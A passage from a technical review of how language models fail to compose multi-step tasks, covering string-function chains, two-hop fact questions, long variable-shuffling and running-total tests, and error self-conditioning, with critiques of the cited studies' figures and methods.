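That last rule is stricter than counting effective depth. Suppose a chain alternates the case of "planet", removes the vowels, and alternates the case again. The steps give "pLaNeT", "pLNT" and "pLnT". Each step changes its input, so the chain has an effective depth of three. But the rule excludes it because skipping the first step also gives "pLnT", since the last step resets the case of every letter.

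A second set of chains uses only 11 functions that keep the length of the string unchanged, such as rotations, letter shifts and changes of case. Comparing it with the full set of 21 functions gives a rough idea of how much accuracy falls when the string grows. Shin and colleagues trained a small model on chains of one and two functions. The model reads one character at a time, which rules out token boundaries as a cause of errors. A controller then gave it one function at a time, with the model's previous answer as the input. The table shows how often the final value was right on two samples of 512 chains each.

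| Functions and depth | Test chains | Training chains | Implied accuracy per step, test chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, depth 4 | 85.4% | 87.5% | 96% |
| All 21, depth 5 | 77.3% | 77.0% | 95% |
| 11 length-preserving, depth 4 | 90.0% | 87.7% | 97% |

Keeping the length fixed raised accuracy by nearly five points on the test chains and hardly at all on the training chains. When the test and training chains are pooled, the difference is about two and a half points, which could be chance. Within a limit of 96 characters, growth in length lowered this model's accuracy only a little, although the two sets also contain different functions.

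Later steps were less reliable, however. If the fifth step had been as accurate as the first four, the model should have solved 82% to 85% of the five-function chains instead of 77%. The audit by Shin and colleagues also traces most of the errors to the last functions of a chain. Inherited mistakes don't explain this, because most failed chains contained only one bad step. The error rates of the five steps add up to 26.8%, barely more than the 23.0% of training chains with a wrong answer. No chain had a wrong step and a right answer, so masked errors don't explain it either.

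When the same model had to write out a five-function chain unaided, it solved none of the test chains. Handling the values that arise inside the chains therefore accounted for 23 points of the drop in accuracy, and managing the chain accounted for the other 77. This split is specific to a model never trained on more than two functions together. It could be quite different for CWM, which solves a quarter of such chains unaided.

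### A length-matched atomic test

A similar test would separate the two effects for CWM. The tester first chooses the functions on one set of inputs and measures their accuracy on another, which removes the selection bias. Python then generates the chains under the rules of Shin and colleagues and records the value that each step should receive. The tester gives CWM each step as a single call on three different inputs: a fresh six-letter string, a random lowercase string as long as the recorded value, and the recorded value itself. The random strings follow the method of Larni and colleagues.

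The table shows each step of a chain that repeats "planet", inserts hyphens, removes the vowels, moves the first character to the end, and shifts each letter one place along the alphabet. The result is "-m--o--u-q-m--o--uq".

| Step | Value received in the chain | Length | Random string of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat twice | planet | 6 | vkzowd |
| Insert hyphens | planetplanet | 12 | hqmxtubrwocs |
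| Remove vowels | p-l-a-n-e-t-p-l-a-n-e-t | 23 | zjfeylwqkapnmdvoutgxrbi |
| Rotate by one | p-l--n--t-p-l--n--t | 19 | cwuohrqzaflkkyvemdj |
| Shift letters by one | -l--n--t-p-l--n--tp | 19 | tbgxnoipswqeyhrlazu |

For each version, the tester counts the chains whose five separate calls are all correct. Suppose the shares are 79% on short strings, 65% on random strings of matching length and 45% on the recorded values, and that CWM solves 25% of the chains when it runs them whole. The first and last figures are based on Rahmani's results, and the other two are invented. Length would then account for 14 points of the drop from 79% to 25%, other features of the strings for 20, and the chain itself for the remaining 20. This method also doesn't assume that errors are independent, because a string that is hard for several steps lowers the count only once.

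The tester should keep the prompt format, function definitions and token limit the same throughout, and report unfinished traces in a separate column. The tester should also check every step in the full traces to see whether CWM's first mistake was in applying a function, copying a value or calling the next function.

A hundred chains would be too few for this comparison. Each chain has two outcomes, one when its functions are run as separate calls and one when it is run as a whole, and only the chains where these outcomes differ are informative. McNemar's test, which Larni and colleagues use to compare models on identical questions, also uses only the cases where outcomes differ. If 20 of 100 chains succeed as separate calls but fail as a whole, and 10 do the reverse, the difference could still be due to chance. With 400 chains and the same proportions, the counts are 80 and 40, and chance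 becomes a very unlikely explanation.

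## Composition failures when every part is answered correctly

Rahmani's chain scores are averages, so they don't show whether CWM would have got each step of a particular failed chain right on its own. This is easier to check with factual questions. If a question asks for the capital of the country where a park is located, a tester can name the correct country and ask for its capital separately. The second step then has the same input alone as in the chain, so harder inputs can't explain a failure.

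### Two steps and an immediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the conditional failure rate on 18 two-step tasks, including the five in this table.

| Task | Input | After step one | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the opposite, then translate it into Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |
| Find a park's country, then its capital | Mount Rainier National Park | United States | Washington, D.C. |
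| Find a book's author, then the author's birth year | The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas | John Boyne | 1971 |
| Drop the last letter, then reverse the rest | responsible | responsibl | lbisnopser |

The models saw ten examples and then answered immediately. Some tasks allow a second route, such as translating a word before finding its opposite. An item from these tasks counted only if the model got the steps of both routes right.

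When the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 solved every step of an item, it still failed the composition 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. Across the 18 tasks, the share of items on which the model solved every step did not correlate with the share on which it also solved the composition.

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared more models on the first four tasks in the table, with 100 items each. The conditional failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion). In the open OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Most of the improvement came at smaller sizes, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the one with 70 billion.

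Models that reason before answering, with up to 2,000 tokens to do so, failed less often. The composition failure rate was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. The difference was smaller between DeepSeek's models, at 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o4-mini to show how much of its advantage over GPT-4o comes from the written reasoning.

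In all these tests, the model also had to work out the task from the ten examples. Ten book titles paired with years could suggest publication dates instead of birth years, and the rule that turns 922 into 2044 is harder to spot than the one that turns it into 1022. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." before the examples, a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. So for larger models, a good part of the original gap probably came from having to guess the task. They didn't run the instructed version on OpenAI's models, and the 49% and 18% may partly reflect the same difficulty.

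### Checking that the facts are stable

A model can answer a part correctly by luck, so some failures that occur when every part is answered correctly may reflect unreliable recall. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Composition Collapse* with a "double gate". They built 390 questions from 79 dated historical events and wrote four versions of the question about each event.

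One of the ranking questions asks for the order of four events: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of World War I. In the first check, the model answers all four versions of the question about each event. All 16 answers have to be right, so a model that dates the telephone to 1876 three times and to 1867 once fails. In the second check, the model answers a separate sub-question about each event, worded to match how the ranking question uses that fact. Its answer to the full question counts only if it passes both checks.

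The correct order is the telephone (1876), the end of World War I (1918), penicillin (1928) and the moon landing (1969). If the model passes both gates but then puts penicillin before the end of the war, it had the dates but failed to combine them.

The stability check removed 15% to 44% of the items that had passed the sub-question check, according to the main text, or 14% to 48%, according to an appendix. Without the stability check, each model's overall failure rate would have been 2.5 to 9.8 points higher. Unstable knowledge therefore inflates the usual measure, but it explains only a small part of the failures in this benchmark.

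The gate also excluded every base model, meaning one not further trained to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge, which seems doubtful for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Its stability score was 0%, but it has surely learned some of these dates, so it more likely failed to follow the answer format.

"Depth" in this benchmark is the number of facts to combine, not the composition depth of nested functions. In f(g(h(x))), g can't start until h returns a value, whereas the model can recall the four dates in the ranking question in any order and then sort them once. Other questions ask which events came after a reference event, or which fell between two others. Their stated depth excludes the reference dates, so a depth-four interval question requires six dates. The depth-four column also includes interval questions with seven candidates, and the next two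 columns include questions with nine and eleven.

The table shows failures among the items that passed both gates. The family rows are for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off.

| Questions | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two events came first | 0 of 17 | – | – | – |
| Which came after a reference event | – | 5 of 13 (38%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | fewer than 5 items |
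| Which fell within an interval | – | 7 of 17 (41%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Ranking | – | 13 of 14 (93%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Qwen3-8B, sum of the rows above | 0 of 17 | 25 of 44 (57%) | 17 of 22 (77%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all questions | 3 of 25 (12%) | 37 of 53 (70%) | 30 of 38 (79%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

Many cells contain too few items to give a precise rate. The paper also reports three different figures for Qwen3-8B at depth eight: 11 of 11 items in its main results, 10 of 11 in the breakdown by family, and 92.3% in a later comparison. All three are high, so the differences matter little here.

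At depth four, Qwen3-8B's failure rate varies by 54 points depending on the type of question. (The paper also mentions a spread of 66 points, which may come from another model.) The sharp rise in failures between depths two and four is therefore hard to interpret, because the deeper questions involve a harder kind of task as well as more facts. Every depth-two question asks about a pair of events more than 50 years apart, and a guess is right half the time, while a ranking of four events has 24 possible orders.

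Beyond depth four, Qwen2.5's failure rate rises only from 70% to 81%. If each added fact carried the same independent risk of error, a 70% failure rate with four facts would imply about 91% with eight. So from depth four on, accuracy falls no faster as facts are added than it would if errors were independent.

The "collapse" in the paper's title refers to a contrast between models that recall single facts with similar accuracy. At depth two, Qwen3-8B failed none of the pair questions, Qwen2.5 failed 12%, and DeepHermes-3, a Llama-based model trained on written reasoning, failed 47%, though that last figure comes from only 19 items. On a larger set of 360 short questions, DeepHermes-3 failed 16%, Qwen2.5 11% and Qwen3-8B none. On a mix of scientific and historical questions, DeepHermes-3 failed 24% and Qwen3-8B 21%. The models probably differ, but the size of the difference depends heavily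 on the questions.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Yu and colleagues audited 251 failures and classified 70 (28%) as scoring or format artefacts, where the model's reasoning was largely right. The audited failures come from the two additional question sets, so the share in the main benchmark could differ. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute 14% to 21% of the errors to such artefacts, but they don't reconcile that range with the 28%.

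Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers strictly. One of the researchers marked 225 of them without seeing Gemini's verdicts. Gemini had rejected about 43% of the answers that the researcher accepted, including 76% of those from Qwen2.5. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so these percentages can't be used to correct the results for the whole benchmark. But they suggest that the true failure rates are lower than the published ones, especially for Qwen2.5.

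Some of the questions are faulty too. One asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which fits, but the answer key has only the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another asks for an event between the invention of the light bulb and the end of World War I, and its key gives the French Revolution, which came about 90 years before the light bulb. Both questions come from the additional sets. The paper's sample interval question for the main benchmark also has two correct options, penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis, although questions are designed to have only one.

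The least reliable result comes from a test in which the prompt supplied all the facts. Qwen2.5 answered every sub-question correctly on 36 of 165 items but reportedly failed 32 of those 36 when it had to combine the facts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is combining facts rather than looking them up. But for one family of 33 items, they report both 97% accuracy, or one wrong answer, and 11 failures among the 12 items whose sub-questions were all answered correctly. These figures can't both be right, so the test can't settle whether combining facts is the main problem.

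### How much written reasoning helps

Yu and colleagues' standard prompt asks for one to four sentences of reasoning, so their main results don't show how well models answer without reasoning. To test whether longer reasoning would help, they reran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, with up to 16,000 tokens. It solved 13 of 18 earlier failures at depth four, 7 of 10 at depth six and 3 of 4 at depth eight, or 70% to 75% at each depth.

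The failure rates in reasoning mode were 29%, 19% and 23% at the three depths, so the rise with depth nearly vanished. Better recall can't explain this, because the model's answers about single facts became slightly less stable. Most of the failures therefore came from too little reasoning before the answer, and the model could combine the same facts when it had space to reason more.

The benefit of the reasoning mode varied a lot between types of question. Qwen3-8B's failure rate on ranking questions across the three depths fell from 24 of 26 (92%) without it to 4% with it. On questions about what came after a reference event, the rate fell only from 13 of 22 (59%) to 53%. Sorting is easy once the dates are written out, which would explain the first result. The second may partly reflect marking, since more reasoning won't help if a question has two correct options and the answer key accepts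 only one. The paper's sample question of this type asks what happened after the signing of Magna Carta, and both the Black Death and the printing press are correct.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no separate reasoning mode, also improved when prompted to think step by step. Its failure rate stayed at about 12% at depth two, but fell from 70% to 39% at depth four and from 81% to 56% (5 of 9 items) at depth eight.

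Removing the request for reasoning lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy, partly because the model declined more questions. On 122 items that had passed the stability check, it answered 26% correctly with the standard prompt and 20% when it could give only an answer. The share of questions it declined, by replying that it had insufficient evidence, rose from 3% to 25%, and was 46% with a plain-text prompt. A conditional failure rate counts these refusals as failures to compose, even though the model didn't combine the parts incorrectly in those replies.

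Step-by-step prompts help less consistently in models that process sound. In *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026), four audio-language models had to find the right segment of a recording, recover the question in it and answer it. Prompting them to take these steps in order raised accuracy on factual questions by 2 to 15 points. On mathematics, two models improved and two got worse. One model's mathematics score rose by 42 points under strict marking, mostly because it had started putting its answers between the required tags.

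Models fail some harder problems even with written reasoning and the intermediate answers supplied. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 divide 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. They then tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on each step alone and on the whole problem. Each model got eight attempts at the whole problem without help, eight with a list of the steps, and eight with the list and all the intermediate answers.

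Each model solved every tested step at least once but never solved the whole problem on 33% to 48% of the problems. The range drops to 24% to 37% after removing problems that an automatic review flagged as marking errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed all eight attempts at the whole problem even when given the answers to both steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, given the same answers, solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts.

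These rates don't apply to mathematics problems in general, because Wang and colleagues chose problems that the base version of Qwen3-8B had failed despite solving the individual steps. They also didn't test the final step alone, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model could therefore fail because the mathematics needed to join the intermediate results is hard, even if it has no general difficulty combining steps.

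### Failing to notice that a task has two parts

Some wrong answers to composed questions are correct answers to one of the parts. An example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* is "Denmark" as the answer to a question about the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that gives such an answer may have failed at the second step or never attempted it.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of error with invented notation. In one task, an asterisk before two words tells the model to replace each with its opposite, so "Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words tells it to swap them, so "Sad Less" becomes "Less Sad". When both signs appear around "Rich Humble", the answer is "Proud Poor". The model already knew about opposites and word order, but it had to learn what the signs meant from the prompt,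 which contained examples of each operation alone and up to ten examples of the two combined.

In most of the 12 open models, adding examples of the single operations lowered accuracy on the combined task, even though those examples show more clearly what each sign does. Raising the number of examples per operation from 2 to 30 lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 7.5 points on average. Adding examples of the combined task raised accuracy.

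When the models were wrong, they had often performed only one of the two operations. As more examples of opposites were added to the prompt, the models became more likely to replace the words without swapping them. Liu and colleagues infer that a model finds the examples that look similar to the new question and copies what happens in them. This matching depended more on the signs than on the words. When the combined examples used an unrelated sign, adding more single-operation examples had little effect.

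Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples didn't reliably help, because the models sometimes applied an operation at the wrong step. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the single-operation examples in the same step-by-step layout, with a special symbol in place of the missing step. This layout showed where each operation belonged.

Most of the models are from 2023 or 2024, so the size of the effect may be out of date. The effect also probably matters less for Rahmani's chains, where the nested calls are written out in the prompt and CWM followed them without trouble on data other than strings.

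### Larger and newer models

The smallest models in these studies have about a billion parameters, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 are from 2024, but newer and larger models still lose accuracy when they answer two-step questions immediately. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off, on chains of facts from the public database Wikidata. Each fact in these chains depends on the one before, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The researchers kept a chain only if the model could answer each of its facts separately, so the error rates are conditional failure rates.

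When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names and 16 decoy chains, every model answered all the two-step questions and at least 94% of the three-step ones correctly. Large models can therefore follow short chains easily, but have difficulty retrieving several facts from memory within one immediate answer. Yu and colleagues concluded the opposite from their flawed test with a much smaller model.

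Accuracy falls on longer chains even when all the facts are in the prompt. Kimi's accuracy fell from 99% at three steps to 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. The implied accuracy per step drops from 99.7% to 81% over that range, so accuracy falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent risk of error.

The models also did poorly when they had to find the path themselves. Given a list of links among 50 to 60 points, they named a direct neighbour of a starting point 99% to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. A random pick would be right about 14% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of named facts because the model also has to rule out the direct neighbours.

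Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4o and other models learned invented facts through fine-tuning. Without written reasoning, they failed to combine two of those facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A model may therefore answer a question about a fact correctly but be unable to use that fact as a step in a longer chain.

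Models have quickly become better at answering multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested this with new factual questions designed to make guessing and memorized shortcuts rare. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, which rose to 60% and 34% when the question was followed by a meaningless count from 1 to 300. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The errors in these results include failures to recall an individual fact as well as failures to combine facts.

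Greenblatt also compared chains with sums of independent facts, such as one person's age at death plus the atomic number of an element. Models did better on sums than on chains with the same number of facts. Yu and colleagues' questions are more like the sums because no date depends on another, so their results may understate how hard a chain of the same length is.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had well exceeded these limits. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests in which a model must answer without first writing any reasoning. One is a lookup task with a varying number of steps. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 63% on this task, and GPT-6 Astra answered all 1,000 items correctly, with chains of up to ten steps.

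Astra still loses accuracy on chains of rarer facts. In Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026), one question starts from a capital city. It asks for the inventor after whom the city's airport is named, the number of letters in the surname, and the element with that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly in all 20 attempts. Longer versions describe the starting point indirectly:

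| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% of 20 attempts | 30% of 20 |
| By its position on a named river | 70% of 50 | 0% of 50 |
| The same, with the river identified by a city on it | 62% of 50 | 4% of 50 |
| The same, with that city identified as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% of 20 | 0% of 20 |

Adding the last step cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%, a larger drop than chance is likely to produce. Astra is a very capable model and almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so its accuracy on that step alone would predict almost no drop. This is only one chain, tried many times, and Subramani ran just 24 prompts in all.

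## Long chains of simple updates

A model that makes occasional mistakes can still do well on chains of two or three steps, but at the same error rate it gets most chains of a hundred steps wrong. With 99% accuracy per step, a model completes 128 steps without a mistake only 28% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it needs about 99.92% accuracy per step, or less than one mistake per thousand steps.

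Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic into a formula for how far a model gets. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model never corrects a mistake, its chance of an error-free run falls to s after about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance, that is 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Tests of single steps can easily miss the difference between the last two. A model with 99% accuracy has a 22% chance of getting 150 calls in a row right, and 150 is the number of calls behind Rahmani's atomic score for the string functions. A product baseline for a chain of 100 steps therefore means little unless the atomic test includes thousands of calls.

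### Constant, rising and provoked errors

Accuracy falls as chains get longer even if every step is equally reliable, so a falling curve alone doesn't show why the model fails. The error rate per step might be constant, it might rise as the chain or the text gets longer, or one mistake might make others more likely because the model continues from a history that contains errors. The table shows what each explanation predicts. A step counts as correct if it correctly updates the value it received, even if that value was wrong.

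| | Constant error | Error rising with length | Errors provoked by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error-free run when the chain doubles in length | Squared | Lower than the square | Squared |
| Accuracy of a late step after a fully correct history | Same as at the start | Lower | Same as at the start |
| Effect of planting wrong answers in the history | None | None | Later steps get worse |

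Provoked errors don't shorten error-free runs, because an error-free run ends at the first mistake. They couldn't lower CWM's score on string chains for the same reason. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. By step 128, its step accuracy, averaged over runs, has dropped from 99% to 96%, but its chance of an error-free run is still 28%, the same as if it had erred on 1% of steps throughout.

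Real data can mix these patterns. If some chains are easier than others, the easy ones make up a growing share of the runs that are still error-free, which can hide a rise in the error rate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that accuracy over long texts can fall more slowly than a constant error rate implies, because the number of key tokens often grows more slowly than the text. This effect helps little when every line changes the value, because each step adds at least one key token.

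### Reassigning five variables

Rahmani tested CWM and OpenAI's GPT-5 on chains of 8 to 128 steps. Each test program assigns whole numbers to five variables, a to e, and then repeatedly shuffles them with lines such as "a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d", which moves the old value of c into a, the old value of e into b, and so on. The values only change places, so they don't get longer or more unusual as strings do in a chain. Later steps can't erase a mistake, because every shuffle is reversible. An answer counts as right only if all five final values are correct.

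GPT-5 was instructed to trace the program carefully but to output only the final values. CWM wrote a trace with each line of the program and the resulting values. GPT-5's accuracy fell rapidly as the programs got longer. CWM's fell too, and according to the post that accompanies the paper, it was 0% at 64 steps and beyond. A model that got each step right about 95% of the time would still get about 5% of 64-step programs right, so CWM's average accuracy per step was probably lower than 95%.

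The traces show that CWM usually went wrong when copying the next line of the program, rather than when updating the values. In one example, a, b and c are 6, 8 and 6, and the next line is "a, b, c = b, a, c". CWM instead writes "a, b, c = c, a, b" and correctly applies that line to get 6, 6 and 8.

These programs are unusually hard to copy because their lines look so alike. Five variables have only 120 possible orders, so if the orders are random, about 6% of the lines in an 8-line program have an exact duplicate, compared with 41% in a 64-line program and 65% in a 128-line program. Wen and colleagues think models copy partly by context. If CWM does this and matches only the last line it wrote, it will often find two places to continue from, especially in longer programs. Rahmani didn't test this explanation, and a model that matched the last two lines would rarely have this problem.

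To measure the updates separately, Rahmani used teacher forcing, inserting the correct command into the model's output at every step so that CWM only had to predict the values. Its accuracy at 128 steps was then about 90%. Rahmani concluded that most failures on long programs come from wrong commands rather than wrong updates.

How strongly the 90% supports this conclusion depends on whether Rahmani gave CWM only the commands or also the correct intermediate states. The paper mentions only the commands, but the accompanying post adds that "the correct intermediate state is injected after each command". If CWM received only the commands, it had to work from its own earlier values, and a mistake at step 40 would have spoiled the final answer. The 90% would then imply that each update was about 99.92% accurate, which would be strong evidence that CWM can carry values through a long chain.

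If CWM also received the correct values, a mistake at step 40 would not have affected step 41. Rahmani scored the final values, so 90% could then be the accuracy of a single update from a correct starting point. At that accuracy, a model would complete 128 updates unaided about once in 700,000 attempts, so the updates would also be a serious problem. The paper's description and worked example both fit the first reading, in which CWM received only the commands, but the post directly contradicts it. A rerun that reports results for both versions would settle which reading is correct.

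Wrong commands aren't the main error in every model. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) examined the first mistake in written traces of a similar shuffling task. Copying errors and wrong updates were the most common mistakes, and wrong updates became the main type on longer sequences in two of the three trace formats tested. Copying errors probably also matter little in CWM's five-function string chains. CWM called the right functions in all 70 of its chains on other kinds of data, and five calls are much easier to keep in order than 64 similar lines.

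### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues used an even simpler task. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total goes from 0 to 88 and then to 57.

Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, so its accuracy on turns with no earlier mistake must have averaged less than 95.5%. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not reach that failure rate until turn 69.

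Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number on each turn, or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly over the turns when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied in the prompt, and faster when they also had to look up each number. This compositionality gap doesn't involve the string problems from Rahmani's chains. The amount of text alone doesn't explain it either, because the tests of lookup alone and addition alone also ran over many turns. The additions do get harder as the total grows, typically to several hundred after 100 turns, but models of this size should rarely fail to add a two-digit number to a three-digit one.

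Some errors were in the format of the answer. Sinha and colleagues put format failures at around 10% overall, and higher for Qwen3-8B. That model sometimes wrote a full sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" where only the total was allowed, perhaps because it needed the extra text to do the calculation.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as right if the model adds the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so wrong totals carried forward don't explain the decline. The model may do worse because the text is longer or because it contains earlier mistakes.

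### Wrong answers in the history

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so their error rate rises with length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect. But when the history contained mistakes, the large models also became less accurate at turn 100, and their accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes grew.

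Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to write the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. Because the answers were planted, this is good evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. If the model had made the early errors itself, a run with many of them might simply have been harder.

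However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs were so short, because each run ended at the model's first mistake, when its history was still correct. The length of an error-free run depends on the model's initial error rate and any increase in that rate as the chain gets longer. Self-conditioning makes accuracy fall faster after the first mistake.

Removing older turns from the prompt helped Gemma 3 12B stay accurate for longer. This removes old mistakes and also shortens the text, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters more. Asking models to check their previous total before each update helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. It hardly helped Qwen3 models in thinking mode.

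Reasoning before each answer seemed to remove the effect in some models. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, or that leaving their earlier reasoning out of the prompt may help. Written reasoning alone wasn't enough, since Gemma 3 models prompted to think step by step still became less accurate as the history contained more mistakes.

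More recent work suggests that thinking doesn't protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, with failed attempts at the same problem in the prompt. Accuracy fell most in smaller open models and less in frontier models. The new solutions resembled the failed ones, and this generally happened even when the prompt labelled the failed ones as incorrect. A failed attempt may be harder to ignore than a wrong total because it contains an argument the model can follow again.

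Models also repeat wrong answers that appear earlier in the conversation. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75% of their incorrect choices repeated one of those answers. With four options and one wrong answer in the prompt, a random wrong choice would match it a third of the time.

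A model can carry a wrong value forward without making a new mistake. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger, adding one each time. Around step 100, Serval changed the model's latest count in the history to ten more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number. Scoring only the final count would mark each run as a failure, even though every later step was right given the value it received. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps.

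### Later steps that are harder

The counter was part of a longer test of whether errors become more frequent over 400 steps. For each ledger entry, Qwen3-8B wrote the count, copied a code in capitals, added two numbers and copied a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the history, and Serval scored each component separately.

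The share of error-free runs declines whether the error rate is constant or rising, so Serval measured the hazard instead. The hazard is the chance of an error at a given step among runs with no earlier error of the same kind.

| Component (first of two machines) | Before step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | no errors | no errors (8,000 steps in all) |
| Recognizing duplicates | 0.19% per step | 1.1% per step |

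The error rate for copying the code and adding the numbers stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step throughout, although the data don't rule out a moderate rise. The three operations each behaved differently in the same long conversation, so no single error rate per step describes the model.

Errors rose late in the run because the later questions were harder, much as a string function is harder when its input has grown. The rise came partly from duplicates of codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, most of which can only occur late in a run. It also came from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates, which went from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740 as more codes accumulated. When a code had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed the duplicate no more often after step 200 (4 of 100) than before it (7 of 120).

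When Serval counted only steps with no previous error of any kind, the error rate for duplicates still rose from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385, and the figures were similar for a second machine. These counts are small, but they support a rise in error that earlier mistakes can't explain.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. The prompt was only about 14% longer at step 100, so its total length is unlikely to be the main reason. The model can apparently add one reliably while its own answers form a regular pattern, but not when something interrupts the pattern. Accuracy on a simple update may therefore drop when the history contains irrelevant text.

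*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a sharper change on repetitive tasks that each have one correct output. Accuracy on whole sequences stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then fell to zero faster than it would with a constant error rate per step. The paper models this drop with a per-step error rate that grows exponentially with sequence length, and attributes the growth to the influence of earlier steps. Earlier mistakes can't explain the growth, because a sequence fails at its first mistake. The length of the sequence, or the difficulty of keeping track of position in repetitive text, would explain the curve better.

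### Chains of whole problems

Each mathematics competition problem takes many steps, so a chain of five can involve thousands of tokens of reasoning. *R-HORIZON* links such problems with simple formulas. In one chain, the answer to a problem about a game is 809. The next problem subtracts 805 from that answer and uses the result, 4, as the number of hours a walk takes.

The table compares more of its results with the rough product estimate used earlier for DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME problems. MATH500 contains easier problems, and R1-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

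| Model and problems | One problem | Problems in chain | Product estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

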